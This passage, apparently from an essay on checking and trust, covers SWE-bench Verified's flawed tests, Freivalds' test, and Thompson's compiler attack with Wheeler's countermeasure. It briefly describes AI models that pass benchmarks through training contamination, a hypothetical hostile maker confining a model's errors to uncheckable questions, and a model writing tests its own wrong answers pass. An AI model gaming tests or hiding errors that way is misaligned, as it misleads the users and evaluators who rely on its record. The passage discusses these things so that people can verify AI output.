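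Programmers face a similar difficulty when they use tests to decide whether code works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI developers have used to measure how well models write code. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. OpenAI introduced the set as "human-validated" and more reliable than the larger collection it came from. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the others may well have better tests.

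Those tests would sometimes have led a user to reject a model's correct answer, whereas Freivalds' test never rejects a correct product. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model trained on a problem and its solution can pass the tests without being able to solve similar problems, so its score is a poor guide to its ability. The user of Freivalds' test avoids the equivalent problem by tossing her coins only after she receives the product.

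### Questions without a cheap check

Checks work best when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm, as with the factors of a large number. Many claims are harder to confirm. If a chess program picks a move as the best one, a user may have no quicker way to confirm it than to search through the game herself. A government that uses a model to predict which of two policies will reduce poverty more may wait ten years for the result, and even then it will not learn what the other policy would have done. If a model ranks one job applicant above another, people may disagree about what would count as a correct ranking.

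When people can't check the answer to a question, they can instead judge the reasoner by its record on questions they can check. Relying on that record still requires some trust in the maker. If Beth's hostile maker had confined Beth's errors to questions that nobody could check, her record would be perfect.

Even an honest maker can publish a misleading record by leaving out failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands of them. Lean can confirm a proof without this information, but a user deciding how much to trust the model's next unverified argument also needs to know about the failures.

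### Who made the checker?

The person who uses a checker also has to consider who made it. Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984) raises this problem for compilers, the programs that translate the source code programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Someone could tamper with a compiler so that it added hidden behaviour to the programs it translated, including new versions of the compiler itself. Programmers could then read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong, because the fault would be only in the translated programs. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create themselves.

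A compiler of this kind is close to what Descartes feared, because the fault also corrupts the means of looking for it. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a check that uses a second compiler from another maker. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then translates the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with either compiler, and the process has no random variation, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. An attacker could escape detection only by also tampering with the second compiler in a matching way.

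Wheeler's method needs a second compiler that does not share the suspect compiler's fault. The second compiler need not be known to be perfect, and it can be slow and old-fashioned as long as it translates the source code correctly. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, which people can then read for faults. The reader of a written proof was in much the same position when she looked for colleagues whose minds differed from hers.

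If a language model writes its own tests, its maker can easily hide an error, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead it to write a test that the answer passes. People can avoid this by checking the answer with a simple program that the model did not write, run on a machine the model does not control.

### Someone must read the verdict

A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that people must still interpret the result of any check with the minds their maker gave them. When Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician has to see the message on the screen, understand it and remember which theorem it was about. When she uses Freivalds' test, she has to compare two short lists of numbers and follow the argument that a wrong answer will rarely pass.

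She can also ask a colleague to read the screen, but then she has to understand his answer. Another machine would only produce another message for her to read. These checks can reduce what she has to trust from a thousand-step proof to a single word and a fairly simple argument. That would satisfy almost anyone with an ordinary worry about mistakes. But Descartes doubted even his ability to add two and three or count the sides of a square, and he would have had no reason to exempt reading one word.
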